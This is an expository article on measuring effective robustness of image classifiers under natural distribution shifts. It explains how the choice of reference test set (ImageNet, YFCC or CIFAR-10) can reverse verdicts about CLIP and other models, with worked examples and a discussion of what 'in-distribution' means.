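# Measuring effective robustness when models are trained on different data distributions

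## Effective robustness and the accuracy line it is measured from

Effective robustness measures how well a machine-learning model handles data unlike its training data, beyond what its general quality would explain. Researchers use it mainly for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. They take a model's accuracy on an unfamiliar test set, subtract the accuracy predicted from its score on a familiar one, and count a positive difference as robustness.

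Effective robustness addresses a weakness in how classifiers are usually tested. Developers typically report accuracy on labelled examples held back from the collection they train on. For a long time the standard collection was ImageNet, with about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. High accuracy on held-back ImageNet photographs guarantees little about accuracy on pictures that other people took for other purposes, let alone on drawings. Such a change in the data is called a distribution shift. Synthetic shifts alter existing test images, for example by adding noise or blur. Natural shifts, the kind relevant here, use unmodified images collected in a different way.

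### Why raw accuracy misleads

Ranking models for robustness by their accuracy on the shifted test set is misleading because better models score higher on almost every test. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one; the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test because its standard accuracy is much higher, even though its accuracy drops 14 points between the two tests and the first model's drops only 5.

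Ranking models by the size of their accuracy drop is also unreliable, because a more accurate model can have a smaller drop without being designed for robustness. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. They drew candidate images from Flickr, from about the same years, and had crowd workers check the labels under the original instructions. Most models lost 11 to 14 percentage points on the resulting 10,000 images. AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, a loss of 12.5 points. PNASNet, one of the best networks of 2018, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss of only 10.7 points, although nobody had designed it for robustness.

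### The line and the logit scale

The pattern across models was remarkably regular. Recht and colleagues found that the ranking of models hardly changed from the old test set to the new one, and that accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was roughly 1.11 times accuracy on ImageNet, minus 20.2 points. That formula cannot hold over the whole range, since it gives a model with 15% accuracy on ImageNet a negative score on ImageNet-V2. Later work therefore stretches both axes before fitting a line, usually with the logit transformation:

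logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is an accuracy written as a fraction, and its logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, while 0% and 100% become minus and plus infinity. Gains near 100% count for more on this scale, so going from 90% to 95% is almost twice as large a step as going from 50% to 60%. The inverse function, expit, turns a logit back into an accuracy.

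In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used the closely related probit transformation (the inverse of the cumulative normal curve) and showed that the trend holds widely, in experiments covering more than 3,000 trained models. For ImageNet against ImageNet-V2, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variance in transformed accuracy across 219 models. For satellite images, where the shifted test set came from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as neural networks. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images in ten classes, the team also varied the model settings, the length of training and the amount of training data, down to 1% of the full set. These changes moved models along the same line. Something other than more of the same training must therefore explain why a model sits well above it.

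Miller's team used a simplified model to explain why the lines appear. In it, the examples of two classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. The shift rescales the distance between the clouds by a factor α, rescales their spread by a factor γ, and pushes them in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen independently of that direction, the probit accuracies before and after the shift lie close to a straight line of slope α/γ, with a deviation of order 1/√d that vanishes as d grows. Pretraining data from elsewhere may break this independence condition because it may contain information about the shift, and a model trained on such data can land above the line.

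Some shifts also have no usable line. On microscope slides of breast tissue, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to break the correlation between accuracies on the two test sets, or even make it negative. Researchers therefore need to check that a line exists for each pair of test sets before measuring distance from it.

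### The definition

Taori and colleagues fitted the line only to what they called standard models, trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet training set without any special attention to robustness. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the resulting baseline function as

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

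where x is accuracy on the reference test set and linear regression on the transformed accuracies supplies the slope w and the intercept b. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = (shifted accuracy of f) − β(reference accuracy of f)

Shi and colleagues call this single-ID effective robustness because it relies on one in-distribution (ID) test set of held-out examples from a model's training distribution. If the shifted test set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, researchers compute the reference accuracy on those same classes.

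A line through two of the models above illustrates the arithmetic, though a real fit uses dozens. AlexNet and PNASNet give w ≈ 0.91 and b ≈ −0.48. ResNet-152 scores 78.3% on ImageNet, or 1.28 on the logit scale. Its predicted logit on ImageNet-V2 is 0.91 × 1.28 − 0.48 ≈ 0.685, which expit converts to 66.5%. Recht and colleagues measured its accuracy there as 67.0%. ResNet-152 therefore has an effective robustness of about half a percentage point, well within the sampling error of a 10,000-image test.

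Some recent work uses the term "effective robustness" for a different quantity. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses it for shifted accuracy divided by reference accuracy, and notes that this departs from the 2020 definition. This ratio still rises with general accuracy. It is 0.78 for AlexNet and 0.87 for PNASNet, although Taori's team placed both networks within 0.3 points of the line.

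A model can also gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate on shifted data. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes designed to mislead it, put models an average of 6.7 points above the line on a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames. But adversarially trained versions of the ResNet-50 network were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary version. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique causes, and want a useful technique to improve both effective and relative robustness.

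### What moved models off the line in 2020

Besides ImageNet-V2, three shifted test sets recur in this research. ObjectNet contains photographs of objects in varied scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The original ImageNet annotators were told to collect only photographs. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes ImageNet-Sketch as containing over 50,000 hand-drawn sketches spanning all the ImageNet classes.

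Taori's team tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, both natural and synthetic. The models included 78 standard ones and 86 trained or modified with a robustness technique, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation. These techniques gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts between datasets. Robustness to synthetic shifts was also a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

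Training on more data was the main exception, but its effect was small and uneven. On ImageNet-V2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images were about 1.5 points above it. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, was 0.23 points below. Training networks on fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of it, lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness. The amount of data alone therefore seems a poor explanation for the gains, at least for datasets up to ImageNet's size.

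Effective robustness was much larger on the renditions in ImageNet-R, where some models trained on extra data were up to 29.1 points above the line. A few techniques also worked there, and one adversarially trained network was 22.7 points above the line. Taori and colleagues cautioned that the extra-data results might reflect additional images that include renditions of a kind ImageNet lacks. They had no count of renditions in the Instagram collection, so they could not tell whether this was the case.

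### CLIP

In 2021, a new kind of model, OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), produced gains far beyond these. CLIP learns from images and the text that accompanies them on the internet. OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement describes the training task as picking out which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets belongs with a given image. To classify pictures of dogs and cats, a user checks whether the trained model matches each picture better with "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat". This method, called zero-shot classification, needs the names of the classes but no labelled examples from the dataset.

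Other groups have since trained CLIP models on public collections, two of which, YFCC and LAION, come up repeatedly. YFCC contains 100 million items from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and most CLIP experiments use YFCC-15M, a subset of 15 million captioned images. LAION consists of image-text pairs from web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and comes in several sizes, including 400 million and 2 billion pairs.

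*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) compared OpenAI's best zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. Any baseline function of ImageNet accuracy therefore predicts the same shifted accuracy for both models, so any difference in their measured shifted accuracy is a difference in effective robustness.

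| Shifted test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |

The two-model line from the worked example predicts 64.1% on ImageNet-V2 for a model that scores 76.2% on ImageNet. The ResNet-101 is almost exactly on the line, and CLIP is six points above it, nearly three times the highest value in the 2020 testbed. The models are less closely matched for ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, because their equal scores are for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and these sets cover only some of them, but the gaps of 40 or 50 points are much larger than any error this is likely to cause. The gap was wider still on a fifth set, ImageNet-A, where the ResNet-101 scored 2.7% and CLIP 77.1%. That comparison is less fair, because ImageNet-A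 includes only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so networks of about that quality score near zero by construction.

Across seven natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift. Almost all of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared when Radford's team used ImageNet's training set to fit a new classifier on top of its features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. The team did not conclude that training on ImageNet causes the robustness gap, because CLIP's large and varied training data, or its use of language, could also have been responsible.

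Later studies reproduced the basic finding, with some limits. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that zero-shot CLIP models pretrained on YFCC-15M, LAION or several other sources were more robust to the ImageNet shifts than supervised models, while CLIP models pretrained on captioned ImageNet images were not robust. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed the gain on natural shifts but found that CLIP generally had no advantage over standard models on its other tests.

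Miller and colleagues tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which involve no language, on CIFAR-10 and its reproduction CIFAR-10.2 without training them on CIFAR-10. These classifiers were also above the CIFAR-10 line, and farther above it than two CLIP models were. Like CLIP, they had been trained on data that did not match the reference test set.

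## How the choice of reference test set reverses the verdict

Effective robustness is a model's actual accuracy on the shifted test set minus its predicted accuracy, so a model can raise it by doing better on the shifted test set or by doing worse on the reference test set, which lowers the prediction. For example, the line through AlexNet and PNASNet predicts 63.9% accuracy on ImageNet-V2 for a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, and 57.2% for a model with 70%. If both models score 65% on ImageNet-V2, the first has an effective robustness of about 1 point and the second has about 8.

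Among models trained on ImageNet, a lower ImageNet score suggests a weaker model, so it is fair to predict lower accuracy on the shifted test set. But a model trained on Flickr photographs may score lower on ImageNet simply because it was trained on different data. Changing only the reference test set, while keeping the same models and shifted test set, is one way to check whether this distorts comparisons.

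### ImageNet models and YFCC models

Shi and colleagues did this in 2023 with 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M. The ImageNet group included both ordinary classifiers and CLIP models, so the comparison is mainly between datasets rather than training methods. To train CLIP models on ImageNet, they made captions by adding the class name to "A photo of a". They also trained models on random subsets containing 5% to 50% of each dataset to get a wide range of accuracies.

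YFCC has captions and user tags but no class labels, so the team had to build a reference test set from it. They searched the tags for ImageNet class names and labelled an image only if its tags matched exactly one class. They then took 50 images from each class with at least 100 labelled images, which gave 22,550 images in 451 classes, and kept these out of the training data. These labels are cruder than ImageNet's, and the team acknowledged that human labelling could produce a better test set. Within each group of models, however, accuracy on the YFCC test set still had a linear relationship with accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which would be hard to explain if the labels were mostly wrong.

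With ImageNet as the reference, the line for the YFCC models lay above the line for the ImageNet models, except at extremely low accuracies. This is the usual result, and it makes the YFCC models look more robust. With the YFCC test set as the reference, the line for the ImageNet models was mostly higher, even though the models and their ImageNet-V2 scores were the same.

The reversed verdict is no more reliable than the original. ImageNet-V2 was built to replicate ImageNet, so models trained on ImageNet may well have a real advantage on it, and using YFCC as the reference also lowers the accuracy predicted for them. Shi and colleagues concluded that models whose training data does not match the reference tend to look more robust, because their accuracy on the reference test set tends to be lower, which lowers their predicted accuracy on the shifted test set.

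Changing the reference test set does not always reverse the verdict completely. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, the YFCC models again did better than ImageNet models of equal ImageNet accuracy, but the two groups scored about the same when the team matched models by YFCC accuracy instead.

### CIFAR-10 models and ImageNet models

In a second comparison, which involved no captions, Shi and colleagues tested 21 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, 89 trained on ImageNet and 38 trained on mixtures of the two. They used CIFAR-10.2 as the shifted test set and mapped ImageNet classes to the ten CIFAR-10 classes to make the answers comparable.

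With CIFAR-10 as the reference, the ImageNet models averaged 3.9 points of effective robustness and the CIFAR-10 models averaged −1.7. Both groups can be off the line because the team fitted it to all 148 models, whereas the 2020 definition uses only standard models. With ImageNet as the reference, the CIFAR-10 models instead scored higher on CIFAR-10.2 than their ImageNet accuracy suggested. ImageNet models thus look less robust than YFCC models when ImageNet is the reference, but more robust than CIFAR-10 models when CIFAR-10 is. Learning from language cannot explain the reversal, because every model in this second comparison was an ordinary classifier.

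Miller and colleagues saw half of this pattern in 2021, when they found ImageNet classifiers above the CIFAR-10 line. They suggested that training on CIFAR-10 may bias a model toward patterns that work better on the CIFAR-10 test set than on CIFAR-10.2. A model trained on neither dataset would not have this bias, so it should lose less accuracy between the two test sets. Consistent with this, the ImageNet classifiers formed a separate line closer to equal accuracy on both sets. They still scored somewhat lower on CIFAR-10.2, which suggests that its images are also harder for current methods, although people do about equally well on both.

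Two further results from the same experiments fit this explanation. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 became more accurate on both test sets but lay on the ordinary CIFAR-10 line. Networks trained only on ImageNet pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, from the CINIC-10 benchmark, were above the line but appeared to be closer to it than the general ImageNet classifiers were. Their training data was also more like CIFAR-10, so the apparent robustness seems to shrink as the training data becomes more like the reference test set.

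### Why the line depends on the training data

In the Gaussian model described earlier, the slope does not depend on the training data, so it cannot explain why two groups of models follow different lines. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco et al., 2022) analyses a related model in which the slope does depend on the training data. The paper uses this related model to study the effects of mixing or filtering datasets, but it also accounts for the reversals.

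In their model, every dataset has a direction in d-dimensional space. Examples of one class lie along that direction, examples of the other lie in the opposite direction, and random noise scatters both. Training on n examples gives a linear classifier that points in the direction of its training data, apart from an error that shrinks as n grows. The simplest such classifier is the average of all the training examples after flipping the sign of those in the second class.

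To classify a new example, the classifier adds up contributions from all d coordinates. The noise in different coordinates is independent, so with many coordinates the total approximately follows a normal distribution. The theorem (Theorem 1 in the paper) states that, as n and d grow in proportion, accuracy on a test set t approaches

accuracy on t = Φ(cos(t, training) · s_t · k)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which the probit transformation inverts. The cosine is of the angle between the directions of the test set and the training data, so it is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The factor s_t measures the strength of the test set's signal relative to its noise, and is smaller for harder test sets. The factor k covers everything else about the trained model. It grows with the quality of the training data and with √(n/d), and falls if the training algorithm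 adds its own randomness.

Since k is the same for both test sets, it cancels when one probit accuracy is divided by the other. What remains is the slope of the line:

slope = (cos(shifted, training) · s_shifted) / (cos(reference, training) · s_reference)

More data or a better algorithm changes k and moves a model along its line, whereas training data from a different distribution changes the two cosines and puts the model on a different line. If the new data lies further from the reference, the denominator shrinks and the slope becomes steeper, unless the numerator shrinks just as much. When the shifted test set is nearly identical to the reference, the two cosines shrink by almost the same amount and the slope barely changes. This may partly explain why CLIP's lead was so much smaller on ImageNet-V2 than on sketches.

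All the lines in this model meet where accuracy on both test sets is at chance level, so the gap between them narrows as accuracy falls. This roughly matches how the YFCC models' lead disappears at extremely low accuracies.

The theorem covers linear classifiers, two classes and independent noise. It explains how a mismatch produces a steeper line, but it doesn't give the angle between ImageNet and YFCC, so we can't use it to calculate the size of the effect for real models.

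### A worked example with two equally good models

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be when two models do not really differ. Suppose the directions of training distributions A and B are 60 degrees apart, and the direction of the shifted test set is midway between them, 30 degrees from each. Let s_t and k equal 1 throughout. Model A trains on distribution A, model B trains on distribution B, and each distribution has its own test set.

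The cosines of 0, 30 and 60 degrees are 1, 0.866 and 0.5. Applying Φ to them gives the accuracies:

| | Test set A | Test set B | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84.1% | 69.1% | 80.7% |
| Model B | 69.1% | 84.1% | 80.7% |

If a researcher takes test set A as the reference and fits the line to models trained on distribution A, the slope is 0.866/1 = 0.866. Model B has a probit accuracy of 0.5 on test set A, so the line predicts a probit accuracy of 0.866 × 0.5 = 0.433 on the shifted set, or 66.7%. Model B scores 80.7%, so its effective robustness is 14 points. If the researcher instead takes test set B as the reference and fits the line to models trained on distribution B, model A gets the same 14 points. Both models score 80.7% on the shifted set, so someone who needs a model for that set has no reason to prefer either.

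Training both models on more data does not reduce the false advantage. With four times as many examples, k doubles, and each model scores 95.8% on the shifted set and 84.1% on the other model's test set. The line then predicts 80.7% on the shifted set for the mismatched model, about 15 points below its actual score. The angle between the training distributions matters much more. With k back at 1 and the shifted set still midway, reducing the angle from 60 to 30 degrees lowers the false advantage to 3.4 points, and increasing it to 90 degrees raises it to 26 points.

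### When a reversal can hide a real difference

The verdict can reverse even when one group of models is better than the other on the shifted data. Suppose the shifted test set in the example lies 20 degrees from distribution B and 40 degrees from distribution A. Model B is now more accurate on the shifted set, at 82.6% against 77.8% for model A. With test set A as the reference, model B appears 17.7 points more robust than predicted, far more than its actual lead of 4.8 points. With test set B as the reference, model A appears 9.7 points more robust than predicted, although it is less accurate on the shifted set.

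The slope formula gives the general condition for a reversal. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the two training distributions, and let r be cos(shifted, B) divided by cos(shifted, A). Model B looks more robust against reference A when r is greater than c, and model A looks more robust against reference B when r is less than 1/c. The two references disagree for every r between c and 1/c. At 60 degrees, that range runs from 0.5 to 2, so both references favour the same model only if one training distribution's cosine with the shifted set is more than twice the other's. On ImageNet-R, where the YFCC models lost their lead without falling behind, the real data seem to be near the edge of this range. That would make sense if YFCC resembled the renditions more than ImageNet does, but the experiment alone does not establish that resemblance.

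The same change in the training data can also produce both real and false gains. In a simulation, Miller and colleagues added either 50 or 100 examples to the original training set from an outside distribution that resembled the shifted data. Effective robustness adds together two effects of these examples. They raised accuracy on the shifted set, which is a real improvement, and they lowered accuracy on the reference set, which pushed the models still further above the original line.

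### Earlier results that need a second reading

Much of the evidence for CLIP's robustness used ImageNet as the only reference test set. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) measured how far models rose above the line for ImageNet-trained models and attributed the gains to the training distribution. It ruled out training set size based on the subset experiments described earlier. Those experiments cannot distinguish real robustness from a mismatch with the reference, because n cancels from the slope in either case. The choice of training data can determine effective robustness partly through its effect on ImageNet accuracy.

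OpenAI's original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, had come close to describing the problem. It reported that high effective robustness seemed to come from minimizing training data specific to the tested distribution, which also lowered accuracy on that dataset. One would expect this if lower reference accuracy were producing some of the robustness.

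A larger model of the same kind, BASIC, behaved similarly. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) reports that when BASIC models were trained on 1%, 10%, 20% and 50% of ImageNet's labelled examples, their ImageNet accuracy rose significantly, while their accuracy on the shifted test sets rose much less or fell. Where shifted accuracy rose, the models lost effective robustness even though they improved on both ImageNet and the shifted test sets, so calling this a loss of robustness is misleading. The models whose shifted accuracy fell did get worse on shifted data, whichever reference test set is used. The paper also extended the trend for zero-shot models and predicted that a model with about 91% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet would reach ideal robustness. That prediction also depends on plotting ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis.

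Pooling models from many sources does not provide a neutral baseline either. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) found no readily apparent linear trend, even on the logit scale, across models trained on a wide range of datasets, and stressed the need for a well-chosen baseline. The slope formula suggests that this is because each training distribution can have its own line.

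A single reference test set remains reasonable when it matches the training data of all the models compared, and researchers still use one. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually increasing image changes, tested whether larger DeiT3 models were more robust than smaller ones. Larger models scored higher on the altered images, but the correlation between size and accuracy on those images was −0.36 after controlling for ordinary accuracy. The researchers attributed the improvement to better ordinary accuracy, not to the additional parameters. In language research, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) also controls for a single in-domain score, measured on the test set of the fine-tuning data. Neither comparison involves models trained on different datasets. Shi and colleagues found contradictory verdicts in that case and replaced the line with a plane fitted to both reference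 accuracies.

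## What "in-distribution" means for a model trained on web data

Shi and colleagues concluded from the contradictory results that ImageNet is the wrong reference for CLIP. That follows only if the reference test set should resemble a model's training data, and researchers disagree about whether it should. They use the same formula for effective robustness but interpret it in two ways that support different conclusions.

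### Two readings of one formula

On a training-data reading, effective robustness compares accuracy on unfamiliar data with accuracy on familiar data, so the reference must be a held-out sample from the model's training distribution. Miller and colleagues defined "in-distribution" as the training distribution and set up their main experiments this way. Shi's team objects to earlier CLIP studies on these grounds.

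Under the test-pair reading, robustness depends only on a model's accuracy on two related sets of images. A robust model scores about the same on both, whatever it trained on. The 2020 definition by Taori and colleagues allows this reading because it mentions only a "standard" test set and one with a distribution shift. Nguyen and colleagues adopted the reading explicitly in 2022, describing effective robustness as movement towards an ideal classifier that the shift does not affect, which would lie on the line y = x.

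CLIP and a ResNet-101 both score 76.2% on ImageNet, but CLIP loses 16 points on ImageNet-Sketch while the ResNet-101 loses 51. On the test-pair reading, CLIP is therefore far more robust to the change from photographs to sketches. On the training-data reading, the question is still open, because 76.2% is an in-distribution score for the ResNet-101 but not for CLIP. CLIP might score higher on images like its own training data, in which case its drop to sketches would be larger than 16 points.

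OpenAI's CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, uses both senses. It measures robustness relative to ImageNet, but its discussion of limitations uses CLIP's own training data as the reference, saying that CLIP generalises poorly to data that is "truly out-of-distribution for it". The example is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, on which zero-shot CLIP scored 88%, worse than a simple logistic regression on raw pixels. OpenAI searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images resembling these digits.

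### The argument that ImageNet is a biased reference

The case against ImageNet can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Effective robustness subtracts a predicted accuracy, which comes from a line fitted to ImageNet-trained models.
2. The prediction is fair to a model only if its reference accuracy shows how well it performs on data like its own training data.
3. ImageNet accuracy shows this for ImageNet-trained models but not for CLIP models trained on web data.
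4. A mismatch with the training data tends to lower reference accuracy, and with it the prediction, more than it lowers accuracy on the shifted test set.

Comparisons that use only ImageNet as the reference therefore tend to overstate the robustness of CLIP models relative to ImageNet-trained ones.

Someone who holds the test-pair reading can accept all of this except the premise about fairness. On that view, ImageNet is one of the two distributions being compared, and accuracy on it isn't a proxy for anything else. A model that scores lower on ImageNet but keeps its accuracy on sketches really does have a smaller gap. This view fits equally well with the theorem by Nguyen and colleagues that the slope of a model's line depends on its training data. They treat this dependence as a finding about how training data affects robustness, while Shi and colleagues treat it as a flaw in the measurement.

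Some researchers still use ImageNet as the reference despite knowing of this objection. *Interpreting CLIP* acknowledges that no group of models was significantly more robust once Shi's team added YFCC as a reference. The paper restricts its analysis to shifts from ImageNet, where most zero-shot CLIP models have a clear advantage. Its claims hold under the test-pair reading, but they do not show that CLIP models generalise better beyond their own training data.

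### Whether "in-distribution" is too unclear to use

Nguyen and colleagues argue against tying the reference to the training data, partly because it is unclear what counts as in-distribution for a model trained on a large, generic dataset meant to help with many tasks.

If the training data is public, researchers can hold out a random part of it as a test set, as Shi and colleagues did with YFCC. But they also need labels, and matching tags to class names left Shi and colleagues with a small and perhaps unusual part of YFCC. If the training data is private, outsiders can't build such a test set at all, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation of their approach. They also say it is unclear how to define the training distribution of a model made by averaging the weights of other models.

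Miller and colleagues faced the same difficulty in 2021. They noted that the extra data used in pretraining makes the distinction between in- and out-of-distribution "more subtle", but they still called the task-specific dataset in-distribution, even for models that had never trained on it.

These difficulties make the fairness premise hard to satisfy, but not false. If nobody can measure CLIP's performance on its own training distribution, that doesn't make ImageNet accuracy a good substitute, and researchers may be unable to say whether CLIP generalises unusually well.

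### Whether the shift affects people

The other reason Nguyen's team gives is that an ideal model should not be affected by the shift, for instance because human labellers are not. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* similarly argues that a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should ideally also reach 75% on ImageNet-V2, because people can do so.

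The human evidence comes from *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020). Five of the researchers trained themselves on ImageNet photographs and then labelled a mixture of 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNet-V2. Many pictures show several objects, so the team accepted any label its reviewers had judged valid. The difference between a person's two scores ranged from −0.5 to 0.9 points. Under the same scoring rule, three networks, including one pretrained on a billion Instagram images, scored 5.3 to 8.4 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet.

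This is good evidence that the two test sets are about equally hard for people. But the labellers did not label sketches, renditions or ObjectNet, where CLIP's advantage is largest. It seems plausible that people recognise a drawn banana about as easily as a photographed one, but equal difficulty is still an assumption for those test sets.

Other work suggests that the raw drop on ImageNet-V2 overstates how badly models cope with the change. ImageNet-V2 matched its new images to the old ones using selection frequency, a measure of how often crowd workers accept an image as an example of its class. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that noise in this measure had biased the matching, and that correcting for it left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition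 Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to ImageNet-V2 having more images with several valid labels. Multiple labels cannot explain the whole drop, since Shankar and colleagues accepted every valid label and still found drops of 5 to 8 points.

These corrections matter more for the diagonal than for the fitted line. If ImageNet-V2 is harder, every model scores lower on it and the fitted line moves down, so the difference between CLIP and ImageNet models need not change. But the diagonal, which marks equal accuracy on both test sets, would no longer be the right standard for an ideal model.

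A small gap also doesn't make a model good. A classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 classes scores about 0.1% on both test sets and so lies on the diagonal. Being further above the fitted line is not always better either. In the previous section's invented example, model B scored 69.1% on the reference set and 80.7% on the shifted set. This puts it above the diagonal, so the shift still affects the model but raises its accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem in part of their theory by assuming that every slope is below one and calling a model more robust as its slope approaches one.

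### A hard case: fine-tuning on ImageNet

Neither reading fits easily when a model is trained on a large outside collection and then trained further, or fine-tuned, on ImageNet, because ImageNet is then only part of its training data. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured how effective robustness changes during fine-tuning. They took Big Transfer (BiT) networks pretrained on Google's JFT images, trained a new final layer on ImageNet, and tested the networks after every pass through the data. They also fine-tuned six ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set.

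Effective robustness rose, peaked and then declined during training, and by the end it had vanished on ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1. Networks that started from random weights had no significant effective robustness on these test sets at any stage, so partial training alone does not explain the peak. The BiT network ended on the line for ImageNet-V2 but was still above it for ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and the team did not know why.

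Accuracy on both the reference and the shifted test set was still rising while effective robustness declined. The line that Andreassen's team fitted for ImageNet-V2, with w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896, shows how this can happen. Zero-shot CLIP is about six points above this line. OpenAI fitted a new classifier on ImageNet, which raised CLIP's accuracy there from 76.2% to 85.4%. The line's prediction for ImageNet-V2 therefore rises from 64.2% to 75.8%. CLIP would have had to gain 11.6 points on ImageNet-V2 to keep the same effective robustness, and any smaller gain would lower it.

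On the test-pair reading, fine-tuning made these models less robust. They learned things about ImageNet photographs that carry over only partly to ImageNet-V2, so accuracy rose faster on ImageNet. An effective robustness of zero after fine-tuning means the model is as sensitive to the shift as an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy.

If "in-distribution" refers to the model's training data, there may have been little robustness to lose. Before fine-tuning, the model's ImageNet score was low partly because it had not trained on ImageNet, so the out-of-distribution accuracy predicted from that score was also too low. Fine-tuning reduced this mismatch and raised the prediction. On this reading, the effective robustness measured at the end of fine-tuning is more trustworthy than the peak value. However, there is no obvious reference distribution for a model halfway through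 fine-tuning.

Andreassen and colleagues tested whether the models lose robustness because they forget what they learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but preserved no more effective robustness. The new CIFAR-10 training therefore seems to matter more than the forgetting, which is consistent with both readings.

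A low prediction probably doesn't fully explain the peak. At its peak, the best BiT network correctly classified 10% (237) of the ImageNet images that every standard model in the comparison got wrong, and zero-shot CLIP correctly classified about 8%. These models clearly make different predictions from standard models, but that alone doesn't show that they generalise better.

### What survives fine-tuning

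Other studies found that some effective robustness remains after fine-tuning. *Interpreting CLIP* reports that, averaged over five shifted test sets, CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet had less effective robustness than zero-shot CLIP models but still had a significant amount for almost all pretraining sources.

Shi and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but they fitted the baseline to web-trained models as well as ImageNet-trained ones, which raises its predictions. With ImageNet as the only reference, their fine-tuned CLIP models averaged −1.0 points of effective robustness after pretraining on YFCC and −1.3 after pretraining on LAION. The ImageNet-trained models in the same two comparisons averaged −1.6 and −5.1 points, so the fine-tuned models were ahead by roughly 0.6 and 3.8 points.

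Miller and colleagues found a similar difference in wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, where the shifted test set came from cameras at new locations. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on these photographs followed a different line from networks trained on them from scratch. They suggested that ImageNet's more varied camera angles might have helped. But the line for networks trained from scratch fit loosely, explaining only 54% of the variance.

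All the models had by then trained on the reference distribution, so a mismatched reference is a weaker explanation for these remaining differences. The pretraining data may still have contained images like those in the shifted test set. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) notes that researchers rarely examine whether these test sets are unfamiliar to the models.

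### Choosing a model and judging a training method

The test-pair reading is useful to someone who knows a model's ImageNet accuracy and wants to know how far that accuracy will fall on a particular kind of new image. It needs no information about the training data, so it also works for private models. But accuracy on images like those the model will be used on is a better guide for choosing between two models than effective robustness under either reading.

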